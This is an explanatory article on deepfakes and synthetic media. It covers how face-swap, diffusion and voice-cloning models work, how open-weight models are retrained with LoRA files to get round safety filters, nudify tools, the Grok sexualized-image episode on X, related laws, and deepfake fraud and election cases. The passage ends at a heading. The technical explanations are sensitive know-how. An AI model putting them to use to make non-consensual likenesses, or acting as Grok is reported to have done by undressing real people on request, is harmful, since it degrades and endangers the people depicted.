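# Deepfakes and synthetic media

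## What deepfakes are and how they are made

A deepfake is a realistic video, sound recording or image of a real person that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. The person may appear to say words they never said, or to be somewhere they never were. The name combines "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers, with "fake". It comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who began posting pornographic videos in late 2017 with celebrities' faces in place of the performers' own. A forum of the same name soon formed around the software. Some of what its members made was harmless, such as clips that put Nicolas Cage's face into films he was not in, but much of it was not. In December 2017, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), Reddit users made dozens of nude images of famous women with a face-swap model.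 Reddit closed the forum in 2018, but by then people were using the name for the technique itself. Researchers had been altering footage of faces for two decades (Video Rewrite, a system from 1997, fitted a speaker's mouth to a different soundtrack), but now amateurs could do it at home.

Synthetic media is anything that AI has generated or altered, including landscapes, cartoon animals and faces of people who don't exist. A deepfake is synthetic media that depicts a real person. Deepfakes can be harmless. Film studios use these methods to make an ageing actor look young again, dubbing companies use them to carry a voice into another language, and satirists use them to put politicians into sketches. Such work is usually lawful because the person agreed to it, or because the audience knows what it is watching and the law protects parody, but the file itself may look no different from an unlawful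 one. Fakes can also be made without AI. Anyone can slow down a genuine recording until the speaker sounds drunk, and skilled Photoshop users were joining one person's face to another's body well before 2017, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). AI has removed most of the time and practice this required.

### The original face swap

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts face manipulation into four kinds. A face swap, the method used in the Reddit videos, combines one person's identity with another person's pose, expression and lighting. Reenactment keeps a person's identity but makes the face follow someone else's movements. Attribute editing changes a feature such as hair colour. Whole-face synthesis builds a new face out of random noise, and the result is not a deepfake because it doesn't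 depict a particular person.

Face-swap deepfakes can be made with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, E, compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, its code. The decoder, D, rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt image is close to the original. By itself, an autoencoder only produces a slightly imperfect copy of an image. A face-swap system uses one shared encoder for two people, A and B, and a separate decoder for each.

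The maker collects pictures of A and of B, crops and aligns the faces, and trains the three networks together to minimise

‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ over pictures x of A, plus ‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ over pictures x of B,

where ‖·‖ measures the difference between two images, pixel by pixel. Because E has to serve both decoders, its code comes to hold what the two sets of pictures have in common: the angle of the head, the expression, the light. Whatever is peculiar to A's face ends up in D_A, which trains on A alone, and B's peculiarities end up in D_B. The maker then takes a frame x_A from a video of A and decodes it with the wrong decoder. The output, D_B(E(x_A)), is B's face wearing A's expression at A's angle. What remains is to merge the new face into the frame and repeat for the whole video, a step that *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting such forgeries, illustrates with a fake visibly less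 expressive than the original. In the variant that *OGAN* (2020) sets out, the networks also learn a mask of the face, and only pixels inside the mask count towards the face error, so the background does not distract the training.

The method needs more than a handful of photographs of each person. D_B can generate B laughing in profile only if B's pictures include something like it, and E can encode A's expressions only if A's pictures cover them. The two sets must also overlap, or the codes from A's video will fall in regions where D_B has had no training. Because the networks start untrained, they must also learn what faces are like in general from these two people. The method is therefore specific to its subjects, as Li and colleagues note, and the networks must be retrained for each new pair. Celebrities were the easy targets because hours of footage of them were available online.

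### Adversarial networks and diffusion

Measuring error pixel by pixel can make the output blurry. When several sharp arrangements of eyelashes fit the same code equally well, the output with the lowest expected error is close to their average, which is blurred.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, replace the pixel count with a second network. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image. A discriminator D (no subscript, and no relation to the decoders above) estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on a single quantity:

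min over G, max over D, of: mean[log D(x)] + mean[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first mean runs over real images x and the second over the random inputs z. D raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. G lowers it by producing images to which D gives a high probability. If G matched the real images perfectly, D's best output would be ½ for every image, and the total would be −log 4. In practice, D and G are hard to keep in balance. Training can oscillate without settling, or G can produce little beyond a few images that fool D, which researchers call mode collapse. Face-swap developers mostly added the discriminator to their existing models, so that the decoder's output had to match the pixels and also look sharp enough to pass as a photograph.

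Diffusion models, which took over image generation in about 2022, drop the contest altogether. Training starts from a real image x_0 and mixes in random noise ε, a little more at each step, so that after t steps

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t goes from faintly grainy to pure static. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the step number t and a condition c, and is trained to predict the added noise ε by minimizing the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖². To make a picture, the program starts with static and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise until an image is left. These models train more steadily than GANs in large part because the noise they must predict is known, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a second network that keeps changing.

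### From hundreds of pictures to one

For deepfakes, the important symbol in that loss is c, the condition, which can stand for anything that another network can turn into numbers. With text prompts, each training image comes with a caption, and the network learns which noise to remove so that the result fits the words. Many systems then strengthen this effect by predicting the noise once with the condition and once without it, and pushing the result further in the direction of the difference. A famous person's name in a prompt may be enough to produce a rough likeness if the training data included many captioned photographs of that person. To produce a likeness of anyone else, the model needs a picture of them.

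A face-recognition network can extract what the generator needs from one photograph. Having trained on a great many people, it reduces a face to an identity vector, a list of numbers that stays much the same when the same person turns or smiles. The generator shifts and rescales its internal features by amounts that it computes from this vector. Li and colleagues describe GAN-based face swappers that already worked this way for any pair of people, so the ability comes more from conditioning on the vector than from diffusion. A developer now trains a model once on how faces in general move and catch the light, and the user adds only what is particular to one person.

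In an intermediate stage, users further trained a ready-made image model on pictures of their subject. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some of the most popular of these models were described as using about 200 pictures, and many others as few as 20. Kamachee and colleagues report that one 2022 technique needed three to five. By early 2026, users of the forum that Cui, Wu and Zhang studied in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) needed only one. An image model edits the photograph directly, or a video model uses it as a reference frame and animates it. Deepfakes can therefore now be made of a person with a single picture online, while earlier methods needed as many pictures as exist of a film star.

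### Voices and moving pictures

A voice clone is a speech model's imitation of a particular person's voice. Here too, one general model can imitate different people, given a short recording of each. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in a system that covers 14 languages and was trained on about 500,000 hours of speech. An encoder converts the recording into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length vector that describes the voice (192 numbers in the system of the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). A second network takes the embedding and some new text and predicts, one at a time, speech tokens that represent the sounds to come. A third network, closely related to a diffusion model, converts the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. A vocoder then converts the mel-spectrogram into a waveform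 that a loudspeaker can play.

The embedding holds the voice and leaves out the words because of how Wang and colleagues pair their training data. The sample and the speech that the system must predict are different recordings of the same speaker, so the sample's voice helps with the prediction but its words do not. This also lets a cloned voice speak a language other than the sample's. When the system read Chinese or English text in voices from clips in other languages, speech-recognition software got 3.73% of the words or characters wrong on average, so the output was easily intelligible.

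Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its model, which anyone may download, can clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). In the tests for *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated similarity to the real speaker at 3.87 with a two-second sample, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight, so the benefit of longer samples appeared to level off. Longer samples did help the Turkish system *Alania-2* (2026), whose automatic similarity score rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30. Beyond that length the model broke down, and noise only 12 decibels below the speech made it skip 29–49% of the words. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the listeners heard no clones made from more than eight seconds of speech, and automatic scores are a poor substitute for listeners' ratings. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi,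 Labrak and colleagues (2026) found that the two rank systems differently. Three seconds is therefore enough for a working clone, and half a minute of clean audio provides most of the remaining improvement. The kind of speech the clone has to produce may matter more than the length of the sample. Across read, emotional, meeting and air-traffic-control speech, Baroudi and colleagues found that the kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system, so a good score on sentences from a book is weak evidence that a system can imitate a frightened person on the phone.

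Video models used to produce silent clips. Several current ones generate picture and sound together, so lips match words without a separate step. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), one added layer and a fairly short period of further training were enough to make such a model speak in the voice of a reference clip. The model beat five dedicated voice cloners on automatic measures of similarity. Deepfakes can also be made live. Li and colleagues describe face swappers light enough to run in real time on a phone, and the Qwen model begins to speak 97 milliseconds after it receives its text, a delay too short to interrupt a conversation.

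### What developers can control

A developer can act at several points along this chain. It can filter the training data so the model never learns to draw certain things. It can also refuse prompts, check the output before the user receives it, or require the consent of any real person whose likeness is involved. OpenAI did most of this in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, the first widely noticed model to make near-photographic images from text. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company removed explicit images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, screened the results and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers got some sexual images past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of anyone using the model at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

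Consent is the hardest of these to check. Hawkins and colleagues want hosting sites to demand evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, describe a site that took people's word instead. They examined paid requests on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, and found four in which the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures or that person's spouse. Nobody could verify these claims, and one requester made the claim only after other users had objected.

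OpenAI's controls on DALL-E 2 all depended on the model running on the company's own servers. Closed models like this can still be misused, as xAI's Grok was on a mass scale in December 2025, but their owners can quickly tighten the rules. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in this form in August 2022, it included a filter for explicit output and a licence that users had to accept. The filter was separate software, so users who ran the model on their own computers could leave it out, and the licence was unenforceable for much the same reason.

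Filtering the training data is more robust, because it shapes the parameters themselves. Comparing versions of Stable Diffusion is close to a natural experiment. Version 1 was trained on largely unfiltered web images, and version 2 on a set from which Stability AI had removed adult content. The company published no details of any filtering for the later SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms and got 128 results for version 2, over 179,000 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Those figures overstate the filter's effect, since users disliked version 2 for other reasons and made less of everything with it. The ratio of explicit to ordinary variants is a fairer measure, and it still differed clearly, at 0.20 for version 2, 0.49 for version 1 and 0.69 for SDXL.

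But further training can put back what a filter kept out, and it now takes little computing power. A network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves such a table W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin table and a short, wide one, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 needs only 128,000. Anyone with the same base model can add the resulting small file to make it produce a new drawing style or a particular woman's face. Some researchers try to remove abilities from a model so thoroughly that retraining does not easily restore them. One method that Kamachee and colleagues cite withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images, which makes misuse harder but still possible. They also reviewed the published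 documents of ten popular open-weight video models and found no developer that reported testing its model against this kind of retraining.

Much of the evidence on how people use this freedom comes from the sites where they share the resulting files. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Four in five were LoRA files, and one user had uploaded 975 of the variants. The tag was broad, and one of the people it covered had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Among about 2,000 variants of real people examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general host for AI models, 96% depicted women.

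In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). By July users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, later searched eight sites for models whose makers advertised a prohibited use. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. The 935 is not evidence of a fall from 34,439, because they searched by keyword and did not attempt a full count. *Monet* provides better evidence on copying. About 41% of the models in its sample were mirrors of files from another site, and 12% remained available after the original site had banned them. Among the explicit models that Cui and colleagues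 traced from forum links to one archive, a much larger share, 63%, had disappeared from their first host at least once and could still be downloaded.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) nonetheless treats Civitai's policy as proof that hosts can act and that outsiders can measure the effect. That seems right for models made to depict a specific person, since a ban makes the files harder to find and most people who want one won't search for archived copies. But methods that work from a single photograph don't require a separate model of the person, so hosts have no such file to remove.

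## Sexual images of real people and the laws against them

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. A nudify tool is software that makes fake NCII from a photo of a clothed person, often taken from the victim's social media account. A customer uploads the photo to a website or app, pays, and receives a nude picture or a short sexual video. Some customers keep the result to themselves, while others share it in a group chat, post it under the victim's name, or send it to the victim with a demand for money.

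Blackmailers no longer need a genuine sexual image of their victim. In February 2025 Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, killed himself after an extortionist sent him an AI-generated nude of himself and demanded $3,000, according to his parents. Victims who speak to researchers and reporters describe humiliation, constant worry about who has seen the images, and withdrawal from school, work or the internet. Knowing that a picture is fake doesn't spare them much of this, because other people may not know and the picture is degrading either way.

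The tools are sold using ordinary retail methods. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, watched the business from August 2025 to March 2026. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane describes services that sell credits, under names such as "gems" or "desires", which customers spend on images and videos. The services also pay affiliates a share of the revenue from customers they refer. One prominent service advertises that its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify the figure, and the service has an incentive to inflate it.

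Promoters put much of their effort into disguise because the large platforms have rules against this trade. Four networks of Facebook pages ran ads that promised to bring a photo "to life" and linked to the tools through harmless-looking web addresses. Some of these sites had code meant to show automated checkers an innocent page. Other promoters planted PDFs stuffed with search terms on the websites of universities and American state agencies, very likely because search engines rank those sites highly. On X, about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, posted more than 74,000 advertisements for a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. The ten busiest accounts that Patane checked got little or no response, so the size of the network is better evidence of the promoters' persistence than of how many people they reached.

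### Grok on X

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X began letting users ask Grok, the chatbot of its owner xAI, to edit real photos. Grok's account posted the results publicly, and users didn't have to find a nudify site or pay for credits. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

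The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes CCDH's table, which classes 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to all the images, that gives roughly 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of likely children. The first figure is quite precise because the sample is large, but the second rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age would add to that uncertainty.

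CCDH counted an image as "sexualised" if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's own bikini picture fits that definition. The sample also does not establish how many of the images showed real people, or how many of those people had agreed, so the three million figure is not a count of NCII. The 23,000 figure is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) either, because a swimsuit image does not automatically meet the legal definition. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless treats 23,000 as a minimum count of CSAM.

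Conger and colleagues used a different method and looked only for women. One AI model picked out the images of women from 525,000 that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January, a second classified them as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexual images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million in 11 days, so the two estimates are much closer than the headline numbers. Neither estimate measures consent, but the reporters found that many users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, and some of the women objected publicly, including one who wrote that she had not given her permission.

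X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January (the New York Times dates this to the 8th) and on 14 January added technical restrictions on undressing real people. The number of images fell sharply after the first step. But Grok's account would still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the limits did not extend to Grok's app and website, where users could generate sexual images in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on the Grok website. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

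Neither of the two main European investigations has reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom has narrowed the case to those duties and dropped, for now, the question of whether X kept pornography from children, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It has not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site. The case does not cover xAI, the company that makes Grok, because Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert.

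The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's functions. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the case as undecided. She found no mention of Grok as a risk in X's three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

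### Schools

In September 2023 more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that boys they knew had put the girls' social media photos through a nudify tool and were sharing the results on WhatsApp. The youngest girl was 11. In July 2024 a youth court convicted 15 schoolchildren of creating child abuse images and of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave them a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Some of the others involved were under 14, the age of criminal responsibility in Spain.

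A month after the Spanish case broke, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey found that male classmates had done the same to them. No criminal charges became public. One girl sued a classmate in federal court, and another, Francesca Mani, campaigned with her mother for new laws. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to produce or share deepfakes for unlawful purposes, including sexual ones. Spanish prosecutors had used existing offences.

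Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. One in eight said they knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. The lower number is the better guide to prevalence, since a whole class may know the same victim. It could still be too low, because some victims never find out and others don't want to report it in a survey.

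### AI-generated abuse material and its training data

Fake sexual images of classmates are part of a larger supply of AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. Such counts depend partly on where analysts look, but more searching can hardly explain an increase of that size. Video models improved greatly over the same period, and users could download and retrain several of them.

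Some image models may have been trained on images of real child sexual abuse. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Stability AI had used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel took links that the dataset's own classifier rated as probably unsafe and compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, so that nobody at Stanford had to look at the images. This and related methods found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations, chiefly a Canadian child-protection centre, confirmed 1,008. Many links were already dead, so the true number was probably higher.

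LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups had helped it identify. Removing the links protects later models but doesn't change those that people had already trained and downloaded. It also doesn't by itself prevent a model from producing CSAM, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two. Thiel therefore recommended keeping images of children out of any training set that includes explicit material.

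### Laws on people who publish

The main American statute is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a genuine picture. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and the ban does not apply to matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image, as blackmailers do, is also a crime. The Act does not prohibit making a fake of an adult and keeping it.

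By August 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes. Some punish making them as well as sharing them, and some let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue people who make or share such images, generally for up to $150,000. The Senate passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives.

Several other countries punish more than publication. Britain had already outlawed sharing intimate deepfakes, and a ban on creating them took effect in February 2026, too late to cover the first weeks of the Grok episode. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images. South Korea went further in 2024, making it a crime to possess or even watch sexual deepfakes, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Australia's federal law, also from 2024, allows up to six years in prison for sharing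 them, or seven if the sharer also made the image.

Much of what Grok produced falls outside the American law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity, sexual fluids or sexual conduct, so a fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini does not count, even if she finds it humiliating. British law is broader and includes images of people covered only by underwear.

### Laws on platforms

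A criminal ban does little for a victim who doesn't know who posted the picture, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act also regulates platforms that host users' content. Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to give people a way to request removal, and to delete the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims still have to find each image themselves. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act.

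Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that requiring platforms to remove reported images within two days will lead to wrongful removals. A platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable under the Act, while one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a penalty, so the safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports. The Act sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Supporters reply that a request must carry a signature and a statement of good faith, that the duty covers only intimate images, and that a platform can restore a picture it deleted by mistake, whereas nobody can recall a fake that thousands of people have copied. The supporters seem to have the stronger argument for most private victims. Their reply is weaker for adult performers who published their own pictures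 and for news photographs that contain nudity, because someone who wants these removed can file the same request, and the platform has two days to decide whether it is valid.

### Laws on makers and suppliers of tools

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists forbidden uses of AI, has banned systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate CSAM. The ban applies to providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use one professionally. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text. The ban on adult NCII does not cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act, so many bikini pictures would probably fall outside this law too.

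Such a law is hard to draft because a general-purpose image model can make the same pictures as a nudify tool. The Act bans a provider's system outright if its intended purpose is to make this material. Any other system is banned only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

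An image editor that undressed people on request, as Grok did last winter, would be hard to defend under this test if the pictures showed intimate parts. Open-weight models are harder to classify. Many need only a LoRA file to produce explicit pictures of a given person, and the Act does not specify whether adding one is a "significant" modification. If it is, the developer of the base model may avoid responsibility, which would fall on whoever supplies the modified version.

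Critics can fairly call words like "reasonable" and "adequate" vague when a mistake may cost 7% of turnover. Defenders can reply that the rule has a clear target and that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. In a debate reported in ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the rule through, described "systems designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) names safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards that could be adequate. The Commission has drafted guidelines, which are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers must therefore follow the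 ban for at least its first month without final guidance.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it has yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. Early evidence gives her some support. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators who keep changing web addresses to avoid being found will be hard to fine. Because they need customers, they are easier to reach through the app stores and social networks where they advertise. The Commission seems to agree. On the day the ban began, it demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

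Minnesota has also banned nudify tools, and xAI has challenged the law in court. American laws like this one must comply with the First Amendment, which protects a great deal of offensive speech. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures, largely on privacy grounds. That reasoning does not automatically extend to fakes, which reveal no private facts about anyone's body. Defenders of the newer laws answer that a realistic fake is closer to defamation, a false and damaging statement about a real person, and that sexual humiliation is a harm in itself. The comparison with defamation is weaker when the maker openly labels the picture as AI, because viewers are then less likely to believe it is real.

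A ban on tools can also restrict software that has lawful uses, such as making art or pictures of consenting adults. The EU's test addresses this by taking into account a tool's purpose and safeguards. In the United States, companies can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most liability for content that other people provide. It is still unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model generated the picture.

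## Impersonation in fraud and politics, and the denial of real recordings

Fraudsters and political forgers, unlike the makers of sexual deepfakes, usually need someone to believe the fake, at least for a few minutes. Their success therefore depends a good deal on what the target can check in that time.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The sender wanted help with a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but joined a video call and saw people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Police told RTHK (2024) that the employee was the only real person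 on the call. The supposed finance chief spent most of the call ordering transfers and ended it in a hurry, and more instructions followed by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, police believe the fraudsters prepared the Arup call in advance from public video and audio of the finance chief, and that no real interaction took place. The fraudsters didn't break into Arup's computers. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source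 software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

A call to the finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory would have stopped the fraud before the first transfer, since a conversation with head office eventually exposed it. An unexpected question during the meeting would probably have worked too, because a recording can't answer, though a criminal with a live face swap could. A second approver for large payments would have helped only if that person had checked the request independently, rather than relying on the same video call or the employee's account of it.

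Hong Kong police had recorded only three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, although the legislator who asked about them cited a study that found a tenfold rise in a year. In one of the other two cases, a fake finance chief used prepared video in a call of nearly 30 minutes to take almost HK$4 million from a trading company. In the other, a gang used face swaps to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. The true number of frauds is surely higher than three, since companies may keep such losses quiet, but the low count still gives some reason to doubt claims of an epidemic.

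### Family calls, investment adverts and the loss figures

In a family-emergency fraud, the caller uses a voice clone of a child or grandchild, describes an arrest or an accident, and asks for money immediately. The person called can defend against this by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number. The same kind of check would have prevented the Arup fraud.

Fake investment adverts work more slowly. *Your Face Is Not Yours* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a CTV News report about an 86-year-old woman in Ontario who saw a deepfake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, on Facebook. The fake Carney promised that the central bank would back an investment of $350. She paid, and someone phoned to say that her money had tripled. Over the following months, callers persuaded her to hand over roughly 900,000 Canadian dollars.

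Cases like hers make losses from AI hard to count. The FBI first reported them separately for 2025, when 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI described losses of $893 million. PPC Land reports that the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those mentioning AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts older adults' losses at $352 million.

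The FBI warns that its figure may be too low, since victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. But the figure can also include complaints that mention AI but don't involve a deepfake, such as when a chatbot wrote the messages or a bogus fund advertised AI trading. It also includes money that the criminals might have obtained without AI. The actual losses from deepfake fraud could therefore be higher or lower than the FBI's figure.

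### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying the votes of Roma people. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. But a legally required pause in campaigning and election coverage before the vote made a rebuttal harder to spread, and Facebook's rules on manipulated media then covered video but not audio. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%. No conviction over the recording has become public.

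Commentators soon called this the first election swung by a deepfake, but Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik dispute that in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024). They point to voters' low trust in institutions, years of pro-Russian disinformation and politicians spreading similar stories without AI. The claim is also doubtful because Smer had led most polls for months, and to reverse the order of the parties, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 of nearly three million voters directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's. Even if Šimečka's party had come first, Fico might have governed, because a third party, Hlas, chose him as its partner. Nobody measured how many voters heard the clip and believed it, so a small effect remains possible.

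On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who was soon identified as the culprit, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording and had the caller ID show the number of a former state party leader. Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC also ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them.

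New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that a jury would excuse the same call before an ordinary election.

### The 2026 midterms and wartime fakes

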